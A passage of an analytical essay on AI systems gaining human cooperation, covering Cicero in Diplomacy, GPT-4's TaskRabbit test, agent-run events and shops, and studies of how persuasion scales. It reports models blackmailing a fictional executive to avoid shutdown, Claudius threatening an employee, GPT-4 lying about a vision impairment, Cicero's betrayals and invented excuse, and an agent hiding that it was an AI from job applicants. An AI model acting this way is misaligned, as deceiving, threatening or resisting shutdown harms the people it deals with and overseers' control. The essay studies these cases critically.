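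In the paper's illustration, Cicero plays Austria and has suggested that Italy help Austria's army into Bohemia. Italy replies, "Could you support me into BUL [Bulgaria] in return?"

Cicero starts by forecasting what every player will do. A model trained to imitate human players uses the board and the conversation to assign a probability to each set of orders. Imitation alone would make Cicero easy to fool. For example, another player could write that he was glad Cicero had agreed to move out of Paris when it hadn't. In the training games, people wrote such messages only after a real agreement, so a pure imitator might move out of Paris even if that were a blunder.

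The planner corrects for this by assuming that each player *i* wants a good result but also tends to play as the imitation model predicts. It looks for a policy (a set of probabilities over possible orders) that maximises

$$U_i = u_i - \lambda \, D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i)$$

Here $u_i$ is the result the player can expect from policy $\pi_i$, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far that policy departs from the imitation model's forecast, $\tau_i$. The larger λ is, the more the predicted player behaves like a typical human in that conversation and the less it focuses on winning. The planner repeats the calculation until the forecasts for different players are consistent with one another. It estimates the value of a position with a model that learned by playing games against itself.

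Cicero then chooses the orders that do best against these forecasts. It gives some weight to orders that fit the conversation, but much less than when it forecasts other players' orders, because the team wanted it to be able to avoid bad moves that people typically make. In the example, it plans to move its army from Vienna to Bohemia with support from the Italian army in Tyrolia.

The next step turns the plan into an "intent", which consists of the orders Cicero means to give and the orders it wants the other player to give. For the other player, Cicero selects the orders that are best for itself from those that the player is reasonably likely to give and that a human might plausibly propose at that point in the conversation (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022, *Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*).

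The language model receives the board, the conversation and the intent, and writes several candidate messages. To teach it to follow an intent, the team labeled every message in the training games with the orders it implied. They trained another model to infer these orders from the conversation, because players lie and change their minds, so the orders they went on to give could differ from what their messages implied. Before training that model, the team removed the 5% of turns that looked most dishonest. One sign of dishonesty was a high probability that somebody would send a message like "you lied to me last turn" on the following turn.

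Finally, Cicero filters the candidates. Sixteen classifiers detect nonsense, and in the tournament games they rejected 53% of messages. Another filter removes messages that don't fit the intent. A third runs the planner again as if Cicero had sent the message, and rejects it if Cicero's prospects get worse. In the example, the surviving message is "Sure thing! I have ordered SER to support GRE to BUL." Austria's army in Serbia will help the Italian unit in Greece move into Bulgaria, which gives Italy a reason to help in Bohemia.

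Cicero repeats the whole process whenever it sends or receives a message, so replies change its plans. In another example, it plays France and offers England a truce. If England agrees, Cicero withdraws its fleet and starts moving its armies away from the coast. If England sends a hostile reply, Cicero attacks. If England agrees but also asks it to leave Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet and keeps its armies where they are.

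### The league result

Cicero played 40 games between 19 August and 13 October 2022, with five minutes for each round of negotiation. The seven players in each game split its points, so the average share is about 14%. Cicero averaged 25.8%, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

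No player wrote anything during a game that suggested they had noticed a machine, though one mentioned a suspicion afterwards. The team told the participants about Cicero after the experiment was over. Brown and colleagues say they waited because they wanted to see whether Cicero could pass as human, and because some players in earlier games without messages had tried to find the program to attack it.

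In its announcement, *CICERO* (2022), Meta said that people "often favored working with CICERO" over other humans, but gave no figures. The paper gives an example of Cicero changing a player's mind with good advice that also suited Cicero. In a test game, Cicero played France, one of the researchers played Turkey, and both wanted Tunis. Cicero told the researcher to take Serbia and Rome instead. When he called those targets impossible, Cicero listed the moves that would capture Rome, and he replied, "hm, you're right".

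### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that Cicero reached this level of play while being "largely honest and helpful" to the people it talked to. Its messages described the moves it planned at the time, even though this could warn an opponent of an attack. In Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie*, Andrew Goff, an expert player on the team, said that Cicero performed better when it didn't lie. He said it learned not to volunteer information but usually answered specific questions honestly.

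Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, went through the game transcripts and called Cicero "an expert liar". In one game Cicero, playing France, arranged with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and afterwards told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that Cicero can't have changed its mind, because it made the promise to England after arranging the attack. In another game a technical fault took Cicero offline for ten minutes. When a player asked where it had been, it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

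The team had already responded on Reddit in December 2022 to the general charge that Cicero lies. Its account, MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero may change its mind about its moves but "does not intentionally lie". Goff added that "you could see when it sent messages it meant them". He was referring to Cicero's internal plans, whereas Park and colleagues worked from the transcripts. When AFP asked about the examples, Meta did not contest them and said that Cicero was "purely a research project" (Ahmed, 2024, *AI systems are already deceiving us — and that's a problem, experts warn*).

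Cicero's design makes both accounts possible. It replanned after every message, so each message in the North Sea episode could have matched its plan when sent, even if the plan changed between messages. The forum post *We need to talk about Cicero* describes this reading and rejects it as absurd because England ends up misled either way. The post is right about the effect on England, but "premeditated" is harder to justify. Cicero considered only the current turn's moves when choosing its messages, and nothing in the published design stores a plan to win a player's trust and exploit it later. The intents it computed during that turn would show whether it ever planned to defend England, but neither Goff nor Park and colleagues cite them.

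Cicero could mislead people without being programmed to betray them. It requested whatever was best for itself, held back messages that hurt its prospects and gave little weight to keeping its word when a better move came up. Its excuse about a girlfriend probably came from the human players whose messages it had learned from, much as LaMDA's "friends and family" probably came from its training text. A change of plan can't explain that excuse, and the honesty measures didn't prevent it because they covered moves in the game.

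### Whether words or moves won the games

A player with excellent tactics can win with mediocre diplomacy, so a high score doesn't show that Cicero was persuasive. Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (*More Victories, Less Cooperation*, 2024) ran 24 games to separate Cicero's tactics from its diplomacy. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. The humans came from Diplomacy forums, received at least $70 a game and knew they would face a machine.

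Before each round of negotiation, the humans entered the moves they were planning. For Cicero, the researchers used the program's internal intents. They counted a player as persuaded if the final orders included a move that someone had suggested and that was not in the player's original plan. They also used software to detect broken commitments, where a player agreed to a move and didn't make it.

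Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Humans and Cicero each tried to persuade in about 8% of their messages, but the humans succeeded about twice as often with other humans.

| Sender and recipient | Persuasion attempts that succeeded | Messages followed by a broken commitment |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 21.1% | 1.5% |
| Cicero to human | 10.9% | 0.8% |
| Human to Cicero | 8.6% | 1.2% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 7.0% | 0.6% |

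The figures for broken commitments are rough, because only about half of the cases the software flagged were real. For persuasion, about 81% of the flagged cases were real. The human players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people. They also lied to Cicero more often. By their own account, they lied in about 5% of their messages to Cicero (273 of roughly 5,150) and about 2% of their messages to each other (45 of roughly 2,280).

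The researchers also had copies of Cicero play 180 games against one another. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages, which were either Cicero's normal messages, only those about moves, or random messages from old human games. The better of the first two kinds gained a copy only 0.2 more supply centres on average than random messages did, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Playing France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. Jonathan May, one of the researchers, said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024) that Cicero is good because it "knows what moves to make", and that it struggles to be really convincing.

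Meta's Diplodocus, which played a version of Diplomacy without messages, also shows how much good moves can achieve. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Markus Zijlstra, who worked on Cicero, recalls that Diplodocus often abandoned areas that people would consider vital and pushed into more defensible ones.

I think this evidence shows that most of Cicero's advantage was tactical, but it doesn't show that Cicero could have beaten people without talking to them. Copies of Cicero were the hardest players to persuade, so games among them are weak evidence of how messages affect humans. According to Vice, people found it hard to collaborate with an early, ruthless version that had learned from games without messages. The persuasion measure also misses some cooperation, such as help that a player had already planned to give. And the players in 2024 knew about the machine and distrusted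 it, while those in the 2022 league had not been warned.

### General language models at the same game

By 2025, general language models could play the full game without the special training Cicero needed. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, gave models a written description of the board and a list of legal moves. Each model played France in 20 games against six copies of Devstral-Small, a model with 24 billion weights. Larger models tended to score higher, although many of the differences were within the margin of error. Even the small models could finish a game, but the game engine rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid.

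Negotiation did not always help the strongest planners. OpenAI's o3 scored 3.1 points more than Kimi-K2, a Chinese model, when nobody could send messages. With messages the gap was 0.65 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with other players held it back from taking their territory. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that o1, an earlier OpenAI model, ended up with far fewer supply centres when the players could negotiate, and suggests that the volume of messages overwhelmed it.

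Duffy and colleagues also tested persuasion directly, in a position where every other power regarded Turkey as an enemy. They instructed the model playing Turkey to improve relations using a particular method. Lies and sincere apologies worked much better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. A fake command from an administrator succeeded about as often as the best of these methods and shifted relations more than twice as far. But Mistral-Small, another 24-billion-weight model, played all the other powers. A person would be unlikely to obey such a command, so these results are better evidence of one small model's weaknesses than of how people respond to persuasion.

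Premeditation is also easier to study in newer models. *When Agents Lie* (2026) had three models play six simpler games in which they wrote a private plan before making public promises. How often a model broke its promises depended heavily on the game. GPT-5.2 did so in 96.7% of trials of one game and 15.3% of another. In most cases, the private plan already described breaking the promise. A similar plan from Cicero's North Sea game might have settled the argument between Meta and its critics.

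Researchers have since combined the two approaches. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines a language model that learns Diplomacy by trial and error, using software tools to move its troops and message other players. These experiments show that a general model can now play Diplomacy without most of the engineering that Cicero required. But none of them tested the models against human players, so they can't show whether broad ability wins more help from people than Cicero's narrow design did.

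### Outside the game

Cicero's partners had joined a game in which they needed allies, whereas the gatekeepers in the AI-box games were supposed to refuse. Cicero's proposals often benefited its partners too, and helping it did them no harm outside the game. Getting help under these conditions is much easier than getting people to act against their interests, though it may resemble many real requests for help, in which both sides stand to gain.

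The game also simplified the planner's work. Diplomacy has fixed rules, a limited set of moves and a score to maximise, and the team had records of thousands of human games to learn from. A program trying to get a stranger to rent a server or collect a parcel would have no list of that person's possible actions and no reliable way to value them. Messages in the game were also short, and Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that time pressure helped to hide Cicero's mistakes. Even so, making the narrow system work took a good deal of human general intelligence. In a post that Communications of the ACM republished, the AI researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis called Cicero an "exquisitely engineered structure with many moving parts".

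Cicero is therefore good evidence that a system without general intelligence can get people's cooperation when their interests overlap with its goals. It used a small language model and didn't plan its conversations beyond the current turn. Cicero is weaker evidence that narrow skill is enough to persuade people, since it persuaded them about half as often as humans did. Researchers have since tested this more directly by training small models specifically to persuade. Cicero isn't evidence that an AI would recruit people for purposes of its own, because its designers gave it the goal of winning.

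Other people could give the same kind of system a different goal. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026), Cicero itself would need substantial re-engineering to work outside Diplomacy, but its method of writing messages to serve a hidden plan could transfer to social engineering, which means manipulating people into giving up information or access. In 2022, Brown and colleagues had already named defrauding a conversation partner of money as one potential misuse of their work.

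## Agents that pay, deceive or threaten people to get things done

An agent with a payment card can offer people money, whereas Cicero could offer its allies only help on the board. A courier who delivers a parcel for $40 doesn't have to agree with the customer, or even know who the customer is. An agent can also lie about who is asking, or threaten someone who refuses. People sometimes help a chatbot because they have grown attached to it, as some users of OpenAI's GPT-4o did, but payment, lies and threats can also work on strangers.

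Since 2023, researchers and companies have let AI agents hire real people. In one famous test, a model lied to the man it had hired. In the best-known test of whether models make threats, the target was a fictional executive.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help. In one test, described in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, GPT-4 hired a worker through TaskRabbit, a website where people take on small paid jobs. It asked the worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 reasoned, "I should not reveal that I am a robot", and that it should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker provided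 the answer.

*The TaskRabbit example*, the log of the test that Alignment Research Center later published, shows how much the evaluators had arranged beforehand. In the prompt, they told GPT-4 that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs and that its task was to hire a human to open an account for it with 2Captcha, a service that solves CAPTCHAs for a fee. The prompt also included a TaskRabbit account, the details of a debit card with $250 on it, and a "fake name", Mary Brown. GPT-4 had no working browser, so a researcher carried out its commands by hand and described each web page to it in text.

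Within this set-up, GPT-4 by itself wrote a clear job description, offered $20, chose a worker and answered his question about which email address to use. He opened the account about 15 minutes after saying hello. But when GPT-4 tried to log in, it met another CAPTCHA and planned to delegate this to a copy of itself, which couldn't have solved it either. GPT-4 asked the worker to solve the CAPTCHA only after the researcher replaced that step with a hint, written as if it were GPT-4's own reasoning, that he knew how to solve them.

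By this time the worker had closed the job and asked for a review. He solved one CAPTCHA from a screenshot and then asked, with a laughing reaction, whether he was dealing with a robot. GPT-4 gave its excuse, and he solved another. It gave him five stars and a 10% tip, but the CAPTCHA expired before it could enter his answer. The researcher ended the test to avoid troubling him again.

The idea of hiring somebody came from the prompt, the worker solved the first CAPTCHA before GPT-4 gave its excuse, and GPT-4 never logged in. Early press reports, such as Joseph Cox's in Vice, relied on the system card, which mentions neither the hint nor the expired CAPTCHA, so a reader could easily conclude that GPT-4 had the idea itself, tricked the worker into helping and got past the barrier. OpenAI also reported that the versions tested were ineffective at replicating themselves and acquiring resources.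 The evaluators deliberately helped GPT-4 because they wanted to explore abilities just beyond the reach of current models.

The blogger thinkingaides, in *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, suspects that very few people who heard the story ever read the log. That is a fair complaint about the retellings, but the published log contains no instruction to deceive the worker that would account for GPT-4's lie. The fake name did suggest deception, though, and the evaluators withheld the exact wording of the opening prompt, so outsiders can't rule out that the prompt encouraged concealment.

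It is also unclear whether the worker would have stopped helping if GPT-4 had told him the truth. He may have believed the lie, or he may not have cared who was paying him. He had already done the same favour once, and the second answer took him about five minutes.

### Events organised by agents

The AI Village is a public experiment in which several agents, each with its own computer, pursue long projects and talk in a group chat that visitors can join. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how four of them organised a gathering in 2025. The staff asked them to choose their own goal, and they proposed writing a story. When the staff hinted that this was a little underwhelming, the agents added a suggestion from Twitter to hold an event for 100 people. Of the projects covered here, this one came closest to being the agents' own goal, but people had asked them for a goal and steered the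 choice.

On 18 June 2025, 23 people met in Dolores Park in San Francisco, listened to a story and voted on how it should continue. They all knew that AI agents had invited them.

The agents nearly failed to get that far. OpenAI's o3, in charge of finding a venue, made up a budget and a phone, and sent only one email to a venue in 26 days. One place that another agent contacted asked for $7,500, which the agents didn't have. The staff eventually told them to stop looking and pick a park. Then o3 made up a list of 93 contacts, and all four agents spent four days searching for it while people repeatedly told them it had never existed.

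Visitors helped the agents through CAPTCHAs and offered to make phone calls for them, but distracted them with cat pictures and a "Liberation protocol". AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline that a Claude model wrote, describes the agents as surprisingly vulnerable to such manipulation. The agents built on Anthropic's Claude were more scrupulous than GPT-4 had been, and tended to hesitate when they had to declare on a website that they were not robots.

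One of the Claude agents found a host by asking on Twitter. Larissa Schiavo writes in *PRIMARY HOPE* that she volunteered mostly out of curiosity. She also thought examples of people responding kindly to harmless requests from AI agents would be useful. She worked with an organisation that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, but she wasn't certain her help would do the agents any good.

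When she was slow to answer an email, the agents listed her in their notes as their "PRIMARY HOPE". She writes that the phrase "went straight for my ego", although she thinks the flattery was probably unintentional. She had already volunteered, so the flattery can't explain why she agreed, but it shows how a phrase in an agent's working notes can affect someone who tries hard not to treat AI systems as people. Most of the audience were people she knew, including her fiancé and one of her bosses, so the attendance is weak evidence of how many strangers the agents could have attracted. One guest, however, said they had flown in from Texas.

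A year later, the staff told a newer group of agents to organise another event. According to AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, which includes another summary written by a Claude model, Schiavo was now the assigned human organiser. She proposed two venues, signed the rental agreement for the one the agents chose, and did the shopping. The agents planned the programme, built websites for the guests and caught a wrong street address before it reached the flyers. More than 70 people said they would come, and 15 did. During the evening one agent repeatedly missed its cue, and when a guest held up a coat hanger to the camera, three agents each gave a different wrong answer.

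### Shops run by agents

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, put an agent in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office and told it to make a profit. The agent, a version of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and asked Andon Labs employees to restock the fridge. The employees had agreed to do this work, so Claudius didn't have to persuade them.

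Anthropic's employees did most of the persuading. The company reports that they talked Claudius into handing out discount codes and giving away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. The shop lost money. Claudius once described a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. When a real employee pointed this out, it threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services". The next morning it announced that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

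Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. Loss-making weeks became rare, but the agents were still easy to deceive. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for a particular name for the shop's AI chief executive. Claudius accepted this, then announced that a staff member called Mihir was the real chief executive. Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* also found ways to get free goods when Anthropic let them test the system. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an AI-generated summary, puts the losses from the trials in offices and newsrooms at over $1,000.

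Claudius also once tried to recruit a person on its own initiative. When an employee reported shoplifting, it asked that person to become its security officer and offered $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It backed off when somebody else pointed out that it had no authority to employ people. Its operators had told it to run a profitable shop, but hiring a guard was its own idea for achieving that. This is a small, harmless example of the kind of recruitment that Bostrom feared.

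Andon Labs has since let agents hire people. It leased a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a company card, and told it to make a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna advertised jobs on Indeed, interviewed applicants by phone and sometimes offered them work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. Luna hired two full-time workers, according to Fortune (2026). Another Andon Labs agent, Mona, found baristas for a café in Stockholm in much the same way, according to Euronews (2026).

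Luna didn't always tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. It explained that mentioning this in a job advertisement "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants". Like Anna in Breakey's abortion example, it withheld a fact because of how the other person might react. Job applicants have a stronger complaint than Bob, because most people would expect to know what kind of manager they would be working for.

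Luna lost the staff rota the day after the shop opened. It also wrote an attendance policy and then lost track of it while one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna recommended dismissing the employee only after Andon Labs told it to look up its own rules. People at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs legally employs everyone in the shop and guarantees their pay, so the workers took much less risk than they would have if only an AI had backed the offer. The shop has made sales but no profit.

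### Marketplaces for hiring people

RentAHuman, which two software developers launched on 1 February 2026, lets agents hire people for physical tasks such as making deliveries, taking photographs and attending events. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, people list their skills and hourly rates, and receive cryptocurrency when they finish a job.

Sign-ups to RentAHuman seem to have far outnumbered completed jobs. More than 518,000 people had signed up by the middle of February, according to a *Wired* count repeated in Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes trying to get work there and earning nothing. The technology writer Al Landes, in *Rent-a-Human*, describes a $40 job to collect a parcel that attracted 30 applicants but was still not done. He also notes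 that researchers could find only 83 visible profiles when the site claimed more than 70,000 registered people, so the sign-up figures may greatly overstate how many people were available.

RentAHuman doesn't appear to have published a count of completed tasks. Its profile at Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, mentions data collection for AI and robotics companies and an experiment with a laundromat managed by an AI. In such work, the company that runs the agent sets the aim, even if the agent picks the worker. But people who sign up to the marketplace have already agreed in principle to work for a machine, so an agent no longer needs to find a willing stranger or persuade one to talk to it.

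### Threats

In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave leading models access to a fictional company's emails, and many of them threatened to reveal an executive's secret to avoid being shut down. The testers had planted the secret and left the models few other ways to prevent the shutdown. Anthropic has since reported reducing this behaviour through training.

This test shows that a model can spot a chance for blackmail and write the threat, but not whether a real executive would have given in, called the police or switched the system off. Claudius's outburst at the Andon Labs employee is the nearest thing to a threat against a real person in these cases. Claudius couldn't have carried it out, because Andon Labs did all the restocking and the email tool it had given Claudius couldn't send real emails to anyone else.

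### The abilities each route needs

Paying people requires less of the system than deceiving or threatening them. Ride-hailing apps already send drivers across cities without persuading them, and no one thinks the apps are generally intelligent. A simple script could have posted GPT-4's $20 job. The system does need money and an account in somebody's name, which the operators supplied in the TaskRabbit test and the shops. The AI Village agents had no money in 2025, and when they tried to thank Schiavo with a pizza, they went from one delivery website to another without managing to order it.

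The agents usually found willing people easily. A single tweet was enough to find a host, and 30 people wanted to collect one parcel. They had much more trouble keeping track of what was true, what they had already decided and what they could do. GPT-4 didn't work out that the man it had hired to get past one CAPTCHA could solve another. A narrow program can hire someone for a task its designers specified in advance, but an agent that has to decide whom it needs, check the work and recover from mistakes needs much broader abilities. Newer models have improved at this, as the second phase of Project Vend showed, though they also had better tools.

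A lie has to fit what the other person already believes. GPT-4's excuse worked, or at least did no harm, because the worker had wondered why a customer who could use a website couldn't solve a picture puzzle, and poor eyesight explained it. Claudius's claim about the blazer failed because everyone in the office knew that Claudius was a language model. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 understood the worker especially well, since poor eyesight is a common reason for needing help with a CAPTCHA and a model could pick up the excuse from its training text.

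To threaten someone, an agent needs something the person fears, usually the exposure of private information, and a believable way to carry out the threat. An agent that manages somebody's email may come across such information without looking for it, so access can matter more than intelligence. But threats are a poor way to get help more than once because they give people a strong reason to report the agent or shut it down, whereas payment gives them a reason to help again. Less than half an hour after first contacting GPT-4, the TaskRabbit worker sent it a code for $10 off its next booking.

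## The 2025 scaling experiments: does a larger model persuade better?

An AI agent that can't pay people to help it may have to persuade them instead. The AI-box games, Cicero's league games and the TaskRabbit test each tested a persuader at roughly one level of ability, so they can't show how much of that ability the task required. Two studies published in 2025 came closer to showing this by having models of very different sizes all try to change people's stated opinions on political issues.

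A model's size is the number of weights it has. Larger models generally know more and reason better, so size is a rough stand-in for general capability.

### Single messages

*Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models. Twenty-two were openly available and had between 70 million and 72 billion weights. The researchers gave these 22 the same post-training, on 10,000 examples of ordinary instructions and answers, so that they would differ mainly in size. The other two, GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were leading commercial models when the experiment took place in spring 2024.

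Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words on each of ten American policy issues, such as assisted suicide and border restrictions. The researchers then asked 25,982 US adults how much they agreed with a position on one of these issues. Some had first read a message by a model, others had read one by a human, and a control group had read no message.

A message from a model of average size moved opinions by 5.8 percentage points, and each tenfold increase in size added about 2.9 points. At that rate, going from 7 billion to 70 billion weights adds 2.9 points, and adding another 2.9 requires 700 billion weights. The commercial models were not significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a Chinese model with 7 billion weights, and no model significantly outperformed the human writers.

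Such diminishing returns don't imply a ceiling, since developers can keep multiplying the size of their models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest a ceiling may be near, because the curve that best fitted their data flattens faster. On that curve, a model with 30 trillion weights would gain only 1.25 points over one with 300 billion. On another curve, which fitted somewhat worse, it would gain perhaps 5 points. The researchers call this comparison exploratory, so the forecast is much less certain than the finding that small models did nearly as well as large ones.

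To find out why some models were less persuasive, the researchers also scored each message on whether it was legible, stayed on topic and argued for the assigned side. Models that averaged two or less out of three had no persuasive effect, while the commercial models already had full marks. After the researchers adjusted for this score, model size no longer predicted persuasiveness. The messages' length, readability, and moral and emotional language didn't significantly predict it either.

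Larger models may therefore have persuaded people better in this experiment mainly because they more reliably wrote a coherent message for their assigned side, which is a very basic skill. This is a correlation, and some other ability that grows with size could explain it.

### Conversations

A 200-word message gives a capable model no chance to answer objections. Several of the same researchers tested conversations in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, the British study that compared two versions of GPT-4o. Its three experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 and covered 19 models and 707 political positions. Hackenburg and colleagues report 76,977 participants, but that figure counts some people more than once, and only 42,357 individuals took part. They could stop after two exchanges and still be paid, but on average they stayed for seven exchanges, or nine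 minutes.

By outside estimates, the largest model, xAI's Grok-3, took about 64,000 times as much computation to train as the smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B. The researchers again gave the openly available models identical post-training. In the first experiment, the smallest model moved opinions by 1.2 points, which is not distinguishable from zero. Models from the same family with 4 billion and 7 billion weights moved opinions by 3.1 and 5.4 points, respectively, and Meta's Llama model with 405 billion weights moved them by 8.7.

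Across all the models, the persuasive effect rose by 1.59 points for each tenfold increase in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text). Among the models with identical post-training, it rose by 1.83 points.

The pattern was much less clear among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways. The estimated gain was 0.32 points per tenfold increase in compute, with a margin of error from a loss of 1.2 points to a gain of 1.9. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than both GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, although GPT-4.5 took an estimated 5 times as much compute and Grok-3 an estimated 12 times as much.

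### Ten times the compute, or different post-training

Hackenburg and colleagues put the effect of a leading model of the time at 10.6 points. With their slope, a model trained on *k* times as much compute should have an effect of

$$E = 10.6 + 1.59 \log_{10} k$$

Ten times the compute gives 12.2 points, a gain of 1.6. A hundred times gives 13.8, a gain of 3.2.

The two versions of GPT-4o, which probably had the same scale and differed only in post-training, were 3.5 points apart across the third experiment. Gaining 3.5 points from compute alone would require multiplying compute by a factor *k* of about 160, since $1.59 \log_{10} k = 3.5$. In conversations where the researchers had added no persuasion training of their own, the gap was 3.15 points, which makes *k* a little under 100. OpenAI's changes to one model over seven months therefore added about as much persuasiveness as the slope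 predicts from roughly a hundredfold increase in compute.

That conversion is rough, because it extends the line far beyond the models tested, and the leading models alone show no clear slope. It also concerns how the best models might improve further, while the lower end of the range is more informative about how little capability persuasion requires. There, size mattered more than any other factor in the study, raising the effect from almost nothing to nearly nine points.

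### Training a model to persuade

In the second experiment, the researchers tried two ways of making models more persuasive. The simpler way was to adjust a model's weights to make it write more like the persuader in 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment.

The other method used a reward model, a second model that scores the first one's replies:

1. The researchers collected 56,283 conversations in which a model had tried to persuade someone, along with that person's ratings before and after.
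2. They trained a version of GPT-4o to read a conversation up to any point and predict how far the person's opinion would move.
3. In a new conversation, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn.
4. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the reply with the highest score.

The table gives the effects in percentage points. The researchers couldn't apply the imitation method to OpenAI's models because they had no access to the weights.

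| Model | No persuasion training | Imitation | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.9 | 6.7 | 9.0 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 7.6 | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 8.4 | – | 8.1 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 8.6 | – | 8.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 11.4 | – | 11.5 |

Imitation made no reliable difference. The reward model made the two Llama models 2.3 points more persuasive on average. With it, the small Llama, which has 8 billion weights, was more persuasive than the ordinary version of the large one, which took about 50 times as much compute to train, and about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The reward model made little difference to OpenAI's models, perhaps because their 12 candidate replies were too similar for the choice among them to matter much.

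Kobi Hackenburg said in the University of Oxford's press statement *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) that very small models "can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as massive, proprietary AI systems". The small Llama was as persuasive as GPT-4o, but GPT-4.5 was still about two and a half points ahead of it in the same experiment.

A more serious complication is that the reward model was itself a version of GPT-4o, so the "small" persuader was a small model that wrote the replies and a large one that chose between them. The small model wrote every word that participants read, which shows that it could produce replies of this quality, but not that it could have picked them out by itself. When the researchers changed the small model's own weights through imitation, its effect rose by only 0.8 points. A much smaller reward model might work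 just as well, but the experiment didn't test one. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people with little computing power could use these techniques to get round the safeguards on commercial models. How easily they could do so depends partly on whether a smaller reward model would work.

Neither part of the system searched ahead through the conversation. At each turn, the reward model picked the reply it predicted would be most persuasive. The system had only a target opinion and a score, and it persuaded people without the explicit planning that Cicero used.

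### Facts, tailoring and talking

The researchers also varied the instructions. In the basic prompt, they told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, and in others they recommended particular strategies. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Telling stories made no difference. Appealing to the listener's moral values did slightly worse than the basic prompt, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader first draws out the other person's views at length.

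These techniques may work better for a human canvasser, whose interest in the other person is easier to believe, but models can recall relevant claims much faster than people can. With the facts prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under the other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Differences in the number of claims accounted for about 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across the study's conditions. The prompts differed in other ways too, so this doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, but it is the best explanation the study offers. Hackenburg and colleagues reasoned that AI might surpass even elite human persuaders because it can supply information so quickly, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based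 dialogue* has since reported that it can surpass them.

Personalising the arguments helped surprisingly little. In some conversations, the model received the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it. In others, the researchers had used this kind of information, along with facts like age, education and party, to train the persuader or the reward model. Across these methods, personalisation added 0.43 points, and no single method added more than one point.

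Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, had already found that messages GPT-4 tailored to individuals were no more persuasive than its generic ones. But Akbulut and colleagues call the findings on personalisation conflicting, and cite a 2024 study in which messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

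In the conversation experiments, the model in the comparison group started with no information about the participant, but it could read and respond to everything they typed. The small effect of 0.43 points therefore measures only what a short file on the participant adds to an ordinary conversation, not what a companion chatbot might gain from what a user confides over months.

Conversation seemed to matter more. GPT-4o moved people's opinions about 41% more when it talked with them than when they read a 200-word message it had written, and GPT-4.5 moved them 52% more. But *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no clear advantage for interaction in a smaller American study.

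The advantage of conversation over a written message may also be short-lived. A month after the first experiment, opinions were still 3.2 points higher among people who had talked with GPT-4o about one of the experiment's ten issues, and 3.0 points higher among those who had only read a message it wrote. The estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that most of the conversation's added effect had faded, and that a short text may be enough to shift opinions lastingly.

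### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues had a language model with web search check 466,769 claims from the conversations. It rated 81% of them more accurate than not. On a sample of messages, its ratings agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers.

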